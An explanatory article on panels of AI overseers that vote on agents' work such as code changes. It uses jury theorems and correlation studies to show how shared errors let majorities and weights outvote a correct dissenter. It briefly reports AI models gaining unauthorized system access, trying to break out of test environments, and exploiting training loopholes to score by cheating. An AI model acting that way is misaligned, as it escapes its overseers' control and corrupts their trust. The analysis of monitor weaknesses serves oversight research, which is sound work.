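# When majority votes and reputation weights among AI overseers suppress correct minority judgments

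## How panels of AI overseers reach a verdict

A panel of AI overseers is a group of AI models that all judge the same piece of work by another AI system, with a rule that combines their verdicts into one decision. Developers use models as overseers because AI systems produce far more text, code and actions than people have time to review. An overseer might grade an answer, check a program for flaws, or watch an agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer largely by itself) for behavior its developer has forbidden. Developers use several overseers because one may catch what another misses, which works well if they make different mistakes. But models with similar training tend to make the same mistakes, so a majority that missed a real problem for the same reason can outvote an overseer that spotted it.

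Suppose an AI agent has written a change to a company's software, and nine overseers review it before it goes live. Eight approve it. The ninth flags it because it judges that a new line lets some users skip a permission check. Each overseer's answer, "approve" or "flag", is its *verdict*, and the ninth overseer is the *dissenter* because its verdict differs from the majority's. If the line does let users skip the check, the dissenter is a correct minority of one, and a panel that approves the change commits a *miss*. If the line is harmless, the flag is a *false alarm*. The company can also postpone the decision by *escalation*, sending the change to a more expensive check, such as a human engineer or a test that runs the code and tries to get in without permission.

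The strength of an eight-to-one split as evidence depends on whether the overseers are *conditionally independent*, meaning that once the true answer is fixed, knowing one overseer's verdict does not help predict another's. For example, among bad changes, one overseer's approval should not make the next overseer's approval more likely.

A made-up example shows how much the strength of a majority depends on whether overseers err independently. Suppose eight of nine overseers approve a change and one flags it, and each overseer flags 80% of bad changes and 5% of good ones. A flag is then 16 times as likely on a bad change as on a good one (0.80 ÷ 0.05), and an approval is 4.75 times as likely on a good change as on a bad one (0.95 ÷ 0.20). If the nine verdicts are conditionally independent, these factors multiply, and the evidence favors the change being good by about 16,000 to 1 (4.75⁸ ÷ 16).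 If the eight approving overseers are instead near copies that always return the same verdict, and only the dissenter errs separately, their eight approvals count as one. The evidence then favors the change being bad by about 3.4 to 1 (16 ÷ 4.75).

Suppose one change in a hundred is bad. If the overseers are near-copies of each other, the chance of a bad change rises from 1% to about 3.3%, which is still low but may well justify ten minutes of an engineer's time. If they are independent, the chance falls below one in a million, and a second look would be a waste. Real panels lie somewhere between. Kohli (2026) found in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* that one panel of nine leading models provided only about two independent votes' worth of information.

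### Why use a panel at all

By early 2024 researchers commonly asked a single large model, usually OpenAI's GPT-4, to score other models' answers. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) argued in *Replacing Judges with Juries* that this was slow and expensive, and that models tend to favor their own outputs. They proposed a panel of three smaller models from different developers: Command R from Cohere (where the team worked), Haiku from Anthropic and GPT-3.5 from OpenAI. Each model scored an answer without seeing the other scores, and a formula combined them.

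The team compared this panel with single judges, using human graders as the standard. On three sets of factual questions, they measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. Kappa equals (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the share of items on which two graders agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

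| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |
| Haiku alone | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| Command R alone | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| GPT-3.5 alone | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| GPT-4 alone | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three sets, at between a seventh and an eighth of the price. Its kappa was only 0.014 higher than its best member's on Natural Questions and 0.004 higher on TriviaQA, and on HotpotQA Haiku did slightly better alone. Haiku alone also beat GPT-4 on all three sets. So on these questions, most of the improvement over GPT-4 seems to come from picking models that suited the task, with pooling adding a little. GPT-4 also did poorly partly because of its instructions. Its kappa on Natural Questions rose to 0.725 when the team told it not to "overthink".

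Other results favor pooling more clearly. The team also had the judges rank chatbots and compared the rankings with those from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of answers. The panel's correlation with the human ranking was 0.917, against 0.883 for the best single judges and 0.817 for GPT-4. The panel also treated the tested models more evenly. On multi-step questions from HotpotQA, the gap between its scores and human scores had a standard deviation of 2.2 points across models, against 6.1 when GPT-3.5 was the judge. On another set of such questions, the team found that each model received its most generous score from itself. Pooling dilutes this favoritism because only one panel member can be scoring its own answer.

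A company choosing one overseer for a new task usually does not know which model will judge best, so a panel is also a sensible hedge. Haiku was the best single judge on two of the question sets and Command R on the third, while the panel came first or close behind on all three.

These results are good evidence that panels can grade answers, but weaker evidence that they work as safeguards. In the question-answering tests, the judges had the correct answer in front of them and only had to decide whether the model's reply contained it, which is much easier than finding a flaw in a permission check. Verga and colleagues acknowledged that they had tried few panels and few settings, and left reasoning and mathematics for later work. Average agreement is also the wrong measure for the running case, because it doesn't count the items on which two judges outvoted a third that was right. A panel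 could improve its average while getting exactly those items wrong. Newer evidence is also less favorable to panels, since in Kohli's tests the best single judge matched or beat the whole panel.

### From nine verdicts to one decision

A company that sets up a panel must decide what each overseer sees. It could show the nine overseers only the changed lines, the whole codebase, or the agent's instructions and written reasoning as well. If the permission check sits in a file that the change does not touch, and the overseers see only the changed lines, probably none of them will flag anything, so there will be no correct minority to outvote. Instructions can also prevent a single overseer from objecting. In Verga and colleagues' tests, advice against overthinking helped GPT-4 but made GPT-3.5's grading much worse and barely changed Haiku's. An instruction tuned to suit most of the panel may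 therefore make the one overseer that would have objected worse at its job.

The company must also decide whether the overseers see one another's verdicts. In Verga and colleagues' panel, the judges did not. Other designs let the models discuss an item before voting, and a dissenter that reads eight approvals may drop a correct objection. The tally would then be nine to zero, and an engineer who looked only at the tally could not tell that any overseer had objected.

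Next, something has to count the votes. Most counting rules fit one formula. Write xᵢ = 1 if overseer i flags the item and xᵢ = 0 if it approves, and let wᵢ be the weight of its vote. The panel flags the item when

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ t

where t is the threshold. Under *simple majority* every weight is 1 and t is the first whole number above half the panel, so nine overseers need five flags. A *k-of-n rule* keeps the equal weights but lets the company set t to any number k from 1 to n. In a *weighted vote* some overseers count for more than others. *Reputation weights* are weights that come from each overseer's record. That record may be an outcome-based score, which uses only past cases whose true answer somebody later established, or an agreement-based score, which measures how often the overseer sided with the rest.

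Under simple majority, the lone flag in the running case has no effect. With weights, it can prevail only if the dissenter's own weight reaches the threshold. If the threshold is half the total weight, the dissenter must count for at least as much as the other eight together, which would take an extraordinary record to earn. Among the k-of-n rules, only k = 1 lets a single flag block a change. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) examines a rule of this sort for AI-written database queries, in which a committee of models accepts a query only when every judge agrees. The dissenter can never lose under such a rule, but it also blocks many good changes. With the made-up error rates from before, and independent errors, 37% of good changes would get at least one flag from the nine overseers.

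When a panel gives scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts, averaging can hide a dissenting judgment. Verga and colleagues averaged 1-to-5 scores in their chatbot comparisons, where three judges often produced no clear majority. Averaging is reasonable for grading, but if eight overseers give a code change 5 out of 5 and the ninth gives it 1, the average is about 4.6, roughly what a panel with a few mild quibbles would produce.

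When a flag clears the threshold, the company might block the change, escalate it, or just write the flag to a log that people read when they have time. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a strong response, in which a classifier that detects a model trying to break out of a test environment blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. The same post reports that automated monitors flagged some of the company's training environments for faults such as loopholes that let a model score well by cheating. In some cases human reviewers dismissed these flags as false positives, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic says it is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. No panel vote was involved, but human reviewers could wrongly reject a dissenter's escalated flag in the same way.

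Finally, whether anyone learns the true answer depends a good deal on what the panel decided. If the company escalates the code change, an engineer looks at the permission check and probably settles the matter within the day. If the panel approves it, the change goes live and nobody has a reason to look again until something breaks, which can take a long time. Anthropic had already disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems when, in August, it found a fourth from January 2026 in transcripts that its first search had missed. Until such a discovery, an outcome-based score leaves the case out, and an agreement-based score counts it against the correct dissenter.

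### What AI developers disclose

By late 2026, the leading developers were using models to monitor agents on a very large scale. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system for the company's internal traffic. It starts with activation probes, which look for warning signs in a model's internal activity, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with its GPT-6 Astra model in September, adds that a parallel system monitors all of Astra's tool-using work for outside users, which takes significant computing power.

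In a setup close to the running case, Anthropic reports that it automatically reviews changes to its infrastructure code before they merge and monitors the transcripts of most internal agent use afterward. Its February 2026 risk report also has a section on monitoring pull requests, which are proposed code changes awaiting approval.

Where the developers explain how one check leads to another, the arrangement can look more like a series of filters than a jury. In its wider search for incidents, Anthropic first scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan had flagged, about 2% of the total. It is hard to see how else to handle that many transcripts. But an alarm gets through only if every stage passes it on. In the terms of the voting formula, this is an n-of-n rule for flags, the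 opposite of the database committee's rule. A miss at any one stage therefore stops the alarm, however accurate the other stages are.

Anthropic's August post and OpenAI's safety overview describe what each company monitors and, in part, what happens after a flag. Neither document gives a rule for combining several models' verdicts on the same item. They also don't state whether more than one model votes on an action, whether some models' votes count for more, or what would happen to a code change that eight models approved and one did not.

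## What jury theorems say when voters share errors

How much one flag should count against eight approvals is a question of probability. In 1785 the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet addressed a version of it by calculating how likely a majority of fallible voters is to be right. Results of this kind are known as jury theorems. Condorcet assumed that voters err independently. Much of the later work drops that assumption, and which conclusions still hold depends a good deal on why the voters err together.

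### Condorcet's theorem

Suppose n voters choose between two answers, one of which is right, and n is odd so that there are no ties. Each voter is right with the same probability p, independently of the others. The majority is then right with probability

P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick which k voters are right. If p is above one half, P rises with n and approaches 1. Three voters who are each right 70% of the time give a majority that is right 78% of the time. Nine such voters give 90%, and 25 give 98%.

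The reason is that two voters added to an existing group change the outcome only if the group was split by a single vote and both side with the losing camp. The changes that correct a wrong decision and those that overturn a right one occur in the ratio p to 1 − p, or 7 to 3 for these voters. If p is below one half, extra voters make the majority less accurate. Nine independent voters who are each right 30% of the time reach the right majority decision only 9.9% of the time.

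The theorem also requires voters to be equally accurate. If one overseer is right 90% of the time and the company adds two that are right 60% of the time, the majority of the three is right only 79% of the time, even if their errors are independent. Weighting the votes can fix this when the company knows how accurate each overseer is.

Independence is harder to restore, because hiding the overseers' verdicts from one another only prevents copying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) stresses that votes can be correlated through common causes even when the voters have no contact. Its examples of such causes are shared evidence, concepts and methods, and conditions such as noise or heat. For AI overseers, the obvious counterparts are the same prompt, the same code excerpt and overlapping training data.

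### Why extra votes stop helping

Let r be the average correlation between two voters' being right. It is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they are always right and wrong together. The vote share, meaning the fraction of the panel that is right, averages p whatever r may be, but r affects how widely it swings from item to item:

variance of the vote share = p(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

This formula comes from the variance of the sum of the votes. Each of the n votes contributes a variance of p(1 − p), and each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs contributes a covariance of r × p(1 − p) on average. Dividing the total by n² gives the formula, which can also be written as p(1 − p) × [r + (1 − r)/n]. As the panel grows, (1 − r)/n shrinks but r remains, because adding voters averages out their individual errors but not the errors they share.

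With independent votes, the variance would be p(1 − p)/n. Setting the two expressions equal gives an effective number of votes, n / (1 + (n − 1)r). If r is 0.25, nine votes are equivalent to three independent ones, and no panel of any size is equivalent to more than four. For nine votes to be equivalent to two, as in Kohli's panel, r would have to be about 0.44.

Ladha (1992), in *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech, and Correlated Votes*, showed that majority votes in large groups still approach certainty of being correct if the average correlation between votes is low enough. Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, extended the result to many other voting rules. The crucial assumption is that the average covariance between voters becomes small as the group grows. The variance of the vote share then shrinks toward zero, and the share settles close to p. Without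 that assumption, the vote share can keep varying, sometimes falling below one half, however many people vote.

Pivato shows that the assumption can hold for voters who influence one another through a social network, as long as the network is not too densely connected. That is believable for a national electorate, where most people have never met, but it seems much less believable for AI overseers. There are few leading developers, and adding a tenth model trained on much the same text as the other nine probably barely changes the average correlation.

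The average correlation r also doesn't determine how often the majority is wrong, because it only describes pairs of voters. The panel's accuracy depends on how often five or more of its nine members are wrong at once, and different patterns of shared error can give the same r. Kaniovski (2008) proved one theorem in which positive correlation makes a jury less accurate, and another that identifies a family of cases in which correlation makes no difference.

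### Voters who follow a leader

One such pattern arises when voters defer to an opinion leader. In a model that Boland, Proschan and Tong introduced in 1989, each voter adopts the leader's answer with probability π and otherwise judges independently. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) expresses this dependence as an ordinary correlation, r, between two voters. If the leader is as accurate as the voters, r = π², so voters who copy the leader half the time have a correlation of 0.25.

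When the leader is wrong, a voter is right only if they don't copy the leader and they judge correctly, which has probability p(1 − π). If this probability is above one half, the majority vote of a large enough group will overrule the leader's mistakes. If it is below one half, the majority vote of a large group repeats those mistakes and is exactly as accurate as the leader. For voters who are right 74% of the time, the threshold is a π of about 0.32, or a correlation of about 0.11.

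Estlund (1994), in *Opinion leaders, independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, argued that the presence of opinion leaders does not easily rule independence in or out, and that under some conditions deferring to them makes a majority more reliable. In a made-up example, nine independent voters who are each right 60% of the time produce a majority that is right 73% of the time. If each voter has a 30% chance of copying a leader who is right 95% of the time, the majority's accuracy rises to 89%. Copying the leader reduces accuracy only in very large groups, where the majority levels off at 95% instead of approaching 100%.

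*Are good leaders truly good?* (2023) concludes, paradoxically, that reliable leaders may be bad for a democracy and unreliable ones good, because Condorcet's theorem can fail when the leader is reliable. This matters more for an electorate of millions than for a panel of nine, which will never get near 100% accuracy anyway. But a similar problem could arise if several developers train their overseers on the answers of one strong model, because that model may act as an opinion leader without having a vote. Each overseer would improve but would also come to share the model's blind spots.

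### Voters who see the same evidence

Accuracy can be capped even when voters don't copy each other. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, considered a courtroom where everyone hears the same testimony. In Condorcet's theorem, each juror in effect gets a separate clue about what happened, so a bigger jury has more clues. In a real trial the evidence is fixed, and a bigger jury only adds more interpretations of it. If the wind carried an innocent person's hair to the crime scene, a thousand jurors are no better protected against the mistake than twelve.

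Their model assumes that the truth influences the votes only through the shared evidence, and that the votes are independent once that evidence is fixed. It also assumes that each juror is more likely than not to read the evidence as an ideal observer would, meaning someone who draws the best possible conclusion from it without knowing the truth. As the number of jurors grows, the probability that the majority matches the ideal reading therefore approaches 1. The majority's probability of being right approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading, and goes no higher. If the evidence misleads on one item in ten, accuracy cannot exceed 90%.

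The cap applies to unanimous verdicts too. In the code-change example, where 1% of changes are bad, suppose the visible lines point to a problem in 90% of bad changes and, misleadingly, in 2% of good ones. If an enormous panel unanimously flags a change, the chance that it is bad is still only about 31%, because the panel has established only what the visible lines suggest. If the panel unanimously approves the change, that chance is about 0.1%, whereas under Condorcet's assumptions it would approach zero. Dietrich and List similarly concluded that, depending on the standard of proof, even a unanimous jury of ten million in a criminal trial might not establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

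Even this limited result requires that jurors usually read the evidence well. If they don't, a larger jury converges on a misreading. The cap can rise if jurors have separate sources. So when the problem is missing context, a company would do better to show its overseers different things, such as the rest of the codebase or the result of running the code, than to get a tenth opinion on the same lines.

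### Competence that varies by problem

Condorcet's theorem assumes that votes are independent and that voters are competent, meaning right more often than not. Realistic cases almost never justify both premises under the same description of the problem. Fixing everything the voters have in common makes their votes independent again, so the theorem could be applied separately to each set of circumstances, but fixing more circumstances makes competence less plausible. Overseers may be right most of the time over all code changes taken together, but presumably not over changes whose flaw looks exactly like a standard, safe piece of code. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a fundamental tension between independence and competence.

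*Epistemic Democracy with defensible premises* (Dietrich and Spiekermann 2011, published in a journal in 2013) offers a theorem designed to accommodate the tension. It assumes that votes are independent given the problem, which includes the true answer and every common cause. Competence, the probability of voting correctly, is the same for all voters on a given problem, but it varies between problems and may fall below one half. It must exceed one half by any given margin at least as often as it falls below one half by that margin. For example, problems on which voters are right 70% of the time must be at least as common as problems on which they are right 30% of the time.

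Under these assumptions larger groups do better, but their accuracy approaches a limit:

P(competence above ½) + ½ × P(competence exactly ½)

A very large group is therefore right on every problem where the typical voter is more often right than wrong, and wrong on those where the typical voter is more often wrong. If the typical voter is more often right than wrong on every problem, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the group grows, as Condorcet concluded.

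Without the requirement on how competence is spread, larger groups can do worse. Dietrich and Spiekermann give the example of economists who face easy problems half of the time and difficult ones the other half. Each economist is right with probability 0.99 on an easy problem and 0.49 on a difficult one, which is 74% of the time overall. A small group is right about three quarters of the time, but an extremely large one is right only half of the time, because it gets every difficult problem wrong.

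That example is a little reassuring for AI panels. At a competence of 0.49, it takes roughly ten thousand voters to make a wrong majority nearly certain, and nobody uses that many overseers to review a code change. But if competence on difficult problems is well below one half, a panel of nine is enough to make a wrong majority nearly certain.

### Nine overseers, easy items and hard items

Suppose nine overseers judge a set of items, 80% of them easy and 20% hard. Each overseer is right with probability 0.85 on an easy item and 0.3 on a hard one, which makes each right 74% of the time overall (0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.3). The nine verdicts are independent given the item's type.

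A majority of the nine overseers is right 99.4% of the time on easy items and 9.9% of the time on hard items. The panel's overall accuracy is 0.8 × 0.994 + 0.2 × 0.099, or about 82%, which is nearly eight points higher than a single overseer's. The panel is therefore a success by the usual measure, even though it cuts accuracy on hard items from 30% to about 10%.

In 1,000 items the panel makes about 185 mistakes, about 180 of them on hard items. In all but eight of these mistakes, at least one overseer has the right answer but is outvoted. The question is whether anyone could identify the right answer from the votes.

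Nine overseers split eight to one when exactly one of them is right or exactly one is wrong. Exactly one is right on 15.6% of hard items (9 × 0.3 × 0.7⁸) and about two in a million easy ones, or 3.1% of all items after weighting by how common each kind is. Exactly one is wrong on 36.8% of easy items and 0.04% of hard ones, or 29.4% of all items. The lone dissenter is therefore right in 3.1 out of every 32.5 such splits, or about 9.6% of the time.

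An engineer who knew only that each overseer is right 74% of the time, and assumed independence, would get a very different answer. The odds in favor of the dissenter would be (0.26 ÷ 0.74)⁷, which makes it right about 0.07% of the time. The same calculation for the other splits gives:

| Split | Share of items | Majority wrong | Majority wrong if votes were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 0 | 19% | 4.2% | 0.008% |
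| 8 to 1 | 33% | 9.6% | 0.07% |
| 7 to 2 | 26% | 20% | 0.5% |
| 6 to 3 | 14% | 37% | 4% |
| 5 to 4 | 8% | 51% | 26% |

Lone dissenters are right only 9.6% of the time, so letting each of them overrule the panel would be a mistake. But that is about 145 times the rate expected if voters erred independently, which is roughly 1 in 1,500. Someone who assumed independence would rarely check whether a lone dissenter was right. When the panel splits five to four, the minority is right slightly more often than the majority.

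These percentages ignore whether the dissenter flagged or approved the item, which is reasonable if good and bad items are equally common. If only 1% of items are bad, a lone flag is right about 0.1% of the time. That is still about 160 times what it would be if errors were independent, but it might be too low to justify having an engineer investigate. An overseer with these error rates would also flag about a quarter of all good code changes, so the example fits grading a balanced set of items better than detecting rare bad ones.

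A larger panel would not help. Accuracy peaks at just under 81.6% with seven overseers, then falls toward 80%, where the panel gets every easy item right and every hard one wrong. Accuracy can fall because the example breaks Dietrich and Spiekermann's requirement, since it has items with a competence of 0.3 but none with 0.7. If a quarter of the easy items had a competence of 0.7 instead of 0.85, the requirement would hold and each extra pair of overseers would improve accuracy, though never beyond 80%.

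The correlation between two overseers in this example is 0.25, so the nine votes are equivalent to about three independent ones. Voters who are right 74% of the time and copy an equally good leader half the time have the same correlation, yet a majority of nine of them is right only 79% of the time, and a majority of a very large group 74%. A company that measured only accuracy and average correlation could not tell which of these panels it had.

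It also could not tell whether dissent on its panel is informative. Suppose, as in Dietrich and List's model, that all nine overseers see the same evidence, that the evidence misleads on 10% of items, and that each overseer reads it correctly 85% of the time. The size of the split is then nearly useless for judging whether the majority is wrong. The majority is wrong 10% of the time when the panel is unanimous, 10% when there is one dissenter, and 10.4% when the vote is six to three. A correct dissenter in this model has misread misleading evidence and is right by luck, so discounting that vote removes only noise.

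The two cases differ in how united the panel is when it is wrong. In the example with hard items, an average of 70% of the overseers agree on a wrong answer, against 85% on the right answer to an easy item, so disagreement is a sign that the majority may be wrong. In the shared-evidence case, a misled panel is exactly as united as a well-informed one. Overseers could also share a blind spot so complete that the panel is more united when it is wrong than when it is right. Suppose each overseer is right 85% of the time on nine items in ten, but only 2% of the time on the tenth. A unanimous panel is then wrong 29% of the time, and a panel with one dissenter only 4.4% of the time. A company that escalated only split votes would miss all the errors in the unanimous ones.

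This kind of example is fairly general, at least for interchangeable overseers. By a theorem of Bruno de Finetti, which Ladha applied to jury theorems in 1993, interchangeable voters from an unlimited supply always behave as if items came in a mixture of types, with independent votes within each type. There may be hundreds of types instead of two, and the company has no list of them. Real overseers are not interchangeable, though, and one that does well on exactly the items the others miss is worth more than these figures suggest.

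### The same problem in software

Software engineers ran into shared errors in the 1980s, when they were trying to make programs reliable enough for aircraft and nuclear plants. One proposal was multi-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program from the same specification and the system takes a vote on their outputs. The idea was that if the teams worked apart, their programs would fail independently.

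Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, showed why working apart is not enough. Let θ(x) be the probability that a program written by a randomly chosen team fails on input x. Two teams working separately both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the chance that both fail is

(average of θ)² + variance of θ

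If programs failed independently, only the first term would remain. The second term is zero only if every input is equally difficult, so any variation makes programs fail together more often than independence predicts. The same formula applies to the nine overseers. A single overseer is wrong 26% of the time, so if errors were independent, two overseers would both be wrong on 6.8% of items. The variance in difficulty adds 4.8 points, for a total of 11.6%.

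The model assumes that all the teams come from one pool and so find the same inputs difficult. Littlewood and Miller relaxed this assumption in 1989. If two groups use different methods and find different inputs difficult, the extra term becomes a covariance between two difficulty functions. This covariance can be small or even negative, and when it is negative, joint failures are rarer than under independence. This is the best theoretical argument for building a panel from different kinds of models, but it holds only if the models tend to fail on different inputs.

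Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the independence assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a small missile-defense program from one specification, without collaborating. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a reference program.

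Six of the programs never failed, and on average a version failed on about 0.07% of inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, while independent failures at the same rates would have produced about 126 such cases. The test statistic was about 100, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once. Some of the shared failures occurred because programmers made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which seems equivalent but isn't when the computer rounds its numbers.

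The experiment used one small problem and student programmers, so the tenfold excess may not carry over to other software, let alone to AI overseers. In a follow-up, Knight and Leveson reported that voting still helped, with majority votes among three versions failing about 19 times less often than single versions. If failures had been independent, the improvement would have been more than 600-fold, so an engineer who assumed independence would have thought the system over 30 times safer than it was.

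Their programs' errors were strongly correlated, but unlike with the nine overseers, there was no input on which most of the programs were wrong. At most eight of the 27 versions failed on any one input, so a vote among all 27 would have been right on all one million inputs. A high correlation among AI overseers' errors therefore does not by itself prove that majorities are suppressing correct dissent. Majorities can do that only on items where most of the panel is wrong, and a company can find those items only by checking verdicts against answers it has established in some other way.

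## How far AI judges err together

Researchers look for shared blind spots by giving many models the same items, with known answers, and comparing their mistakes. Tests on hundreds of models have found that they err together far more often than they would if their errors were independent. It is less clear how much this harms a panel, partly because there are several ways to count a shared error.

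### Measuring shared error

Suppose two judges assess the same 1,000 items, and each gets a 1 for every mistake and a 0 for every correct verdict. The *phi coefficient* is the correlation between the two lists:

φ = (p₁₂ − p₁p₂) ÷ √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the judges' error rates, and p₁₂ is the share of items that both get wrong. If their errors were independent, p₁₂ would equal p₁p₂ and phi would be 0. Two judges who are each wrong on 30% of items would both be wrong on 9% if their errors were independent, and on about 17% if phi were 0.39.

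For a panel of k judges, the effective number of votes is k / (1 + (k − 1)φ), where φ is the average phi over all pairs of judges and replaces r in the earlier formula.

Phi ignores which wrong answer a judge gave. If an item has three possible answers and two judges pick different wrong ones, phi still treats this as a shared error. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure that treats it as a disagreement. They call it chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA:

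CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer at random from the probabilities it assigns. Chance agreement is how often two independent models as accurate as these two would agree if each gave the right option its usual probability and spread the rest evenly over the wrong ones. For example, two models that put 70% on the right option of four would agree by chance 52% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 ÷ 3). If they actually agree 70% of the time, their CAPA is (0.70 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52), or about 0.38. Cohen's kappa has the same form but does not adjust for accuracy, so two good models score as similar just because both are usually right.

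Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used a simpler measure, which is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. This works for multiple-choice tests but not for overseers that can only flag or approve, because each case then has only one wrong answer and the measure is always 100%. Phi is more useful for the panel reviewing a code change.

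All of these error measures normally require known answers, which a company often lacks. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, partly avoided this need by showing two models a pair of claims of which exactly one must be true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must have accepted the same false claim, even if nobody knows which one it is. On three of their datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false, and this check could prove that at least 2% to 11% were. The check cannot detect an error when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. An overseer that rarely contradicts itself will make mostly this kind of error, so the check is weakest on the overseers a company would most like to use.

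### Nine judges, about two votes

Kohli tested nine models from seven developers: GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. In two of the four datasets, MNLI and SNLI, the models judged whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, AlphaNLI, they chose the more plausible of two hypotheses. For these three datasets, 100 people had answered each item, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct. In the fourth, RewardBench, the models chose the better of two chatbot answers. Each test used 1,000 items.

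| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean phi | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 | 0.440 |
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Panel accuracy | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Predicted if independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

The predictions in the last row come from a simulation. Kohli estimated how often each judge gave each answer, depending on the correct answer and on how much people disagreed about the item, and then drew nine votes independently at those rates. On MNLI, the real panel fell 22 percentage points short of the simulated one. Most of the panel's value came from its first few members. Five judges provided 1.96 effective votes on average and nine provided 2.18, while an unlimited number of similar judges would provide about 2.6.

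The MNLI panel was wrong on 280 items, but all nine judges were wrong together on only 51 of them. So in roughly 229 cases, at least one judge had the right answer and was outvoted. Some of those judges were presumably right by luck, since nine votes spread over three answers will often include the right one.

Kohli also reports accuracy by how divided the panel was, which can be converted into vote splits:

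| Split on MNLI | Items | Majority wrong | Majority wrong if votes were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 0 | 319 | 9.1% | about 0.02% |
| 8 to 1 | 178 | 21% | 0.1% |
| 7 to 2 | 132 | 37% | 0.9% |
| 6 to 3 | 144 | 35% | 5.6% |
| 5 to 4 | 116 | 53% | 28% |

On the other 111 items, all three answers got votes. When eight judges agreed against one, the eight were wrong about a fifth of the time, over a hundred times as often as expected if their errors were independent. The dissenter was right less often than the eight were wrong, because with three possible answers both sides can be wrong. Still, disagreement was a warning sign on this task, since the majority's error rate rose from 9% on unanimous items to 53% on the closest votes. If the judges had all been misled by the same evidence in the way Dietrich and List describe, Kohli could have learned almost nothing from the size of the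 split.

Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the answers and adding some randomness to the models' output helped little, all leaving the panel at 2.15 to 2.18 effective votes. Chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, made things worse. Mean phi rose to 0.456, the effective votes fell to 1.94 and accuracy dropped to 69.2%. Kohli attributes this to shared reasoning amplifying shared errors. That may be right, but the experiment measured only the verdicts, and chain-of-thought might simply suit this task badly.

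Choosing models from different developers helped very little. On MNLI, phi averaged about 0.44 for pairs from the same developer and 0.39 for pairs from different developers. The three most correlated pairs all combined models from different developers, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the effective number of votes fell to 1.93, compared with 2.09 for an average seven-judge panel. The best judges tended to fail on the same difficult items.

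Kohli then tried three ways of weighting the votes. Dawid-Skene, a method from 1979, estimates each judge's error rates from patterns of agreement, without knowing the correct answers. Accuracy weighting gives more influence to judges that did well on other items with known answers. The third method, adapted from portfolio theory, gives less weight to judges whose errors overlap.

| Method | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
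|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Dawid-Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Accuracy weights | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Correlation-based weights | 72.4% | 78.4% | 86.2% | 94.1% |

The first two methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and the independent prediction. Correlation-based weights closed about 21% of it on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority on AlphaNLI, so Kohli considers them unstable. The small effect of accuracy weights isn't surprising, because the judges' error rates on MNLI ranged only from 28% to 36%, so their weights would have been nearly equal. None of the three methods can give a judge extra influence only on the kinds of items it handles better than the other judges.

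### How far to trust the two-vote figure

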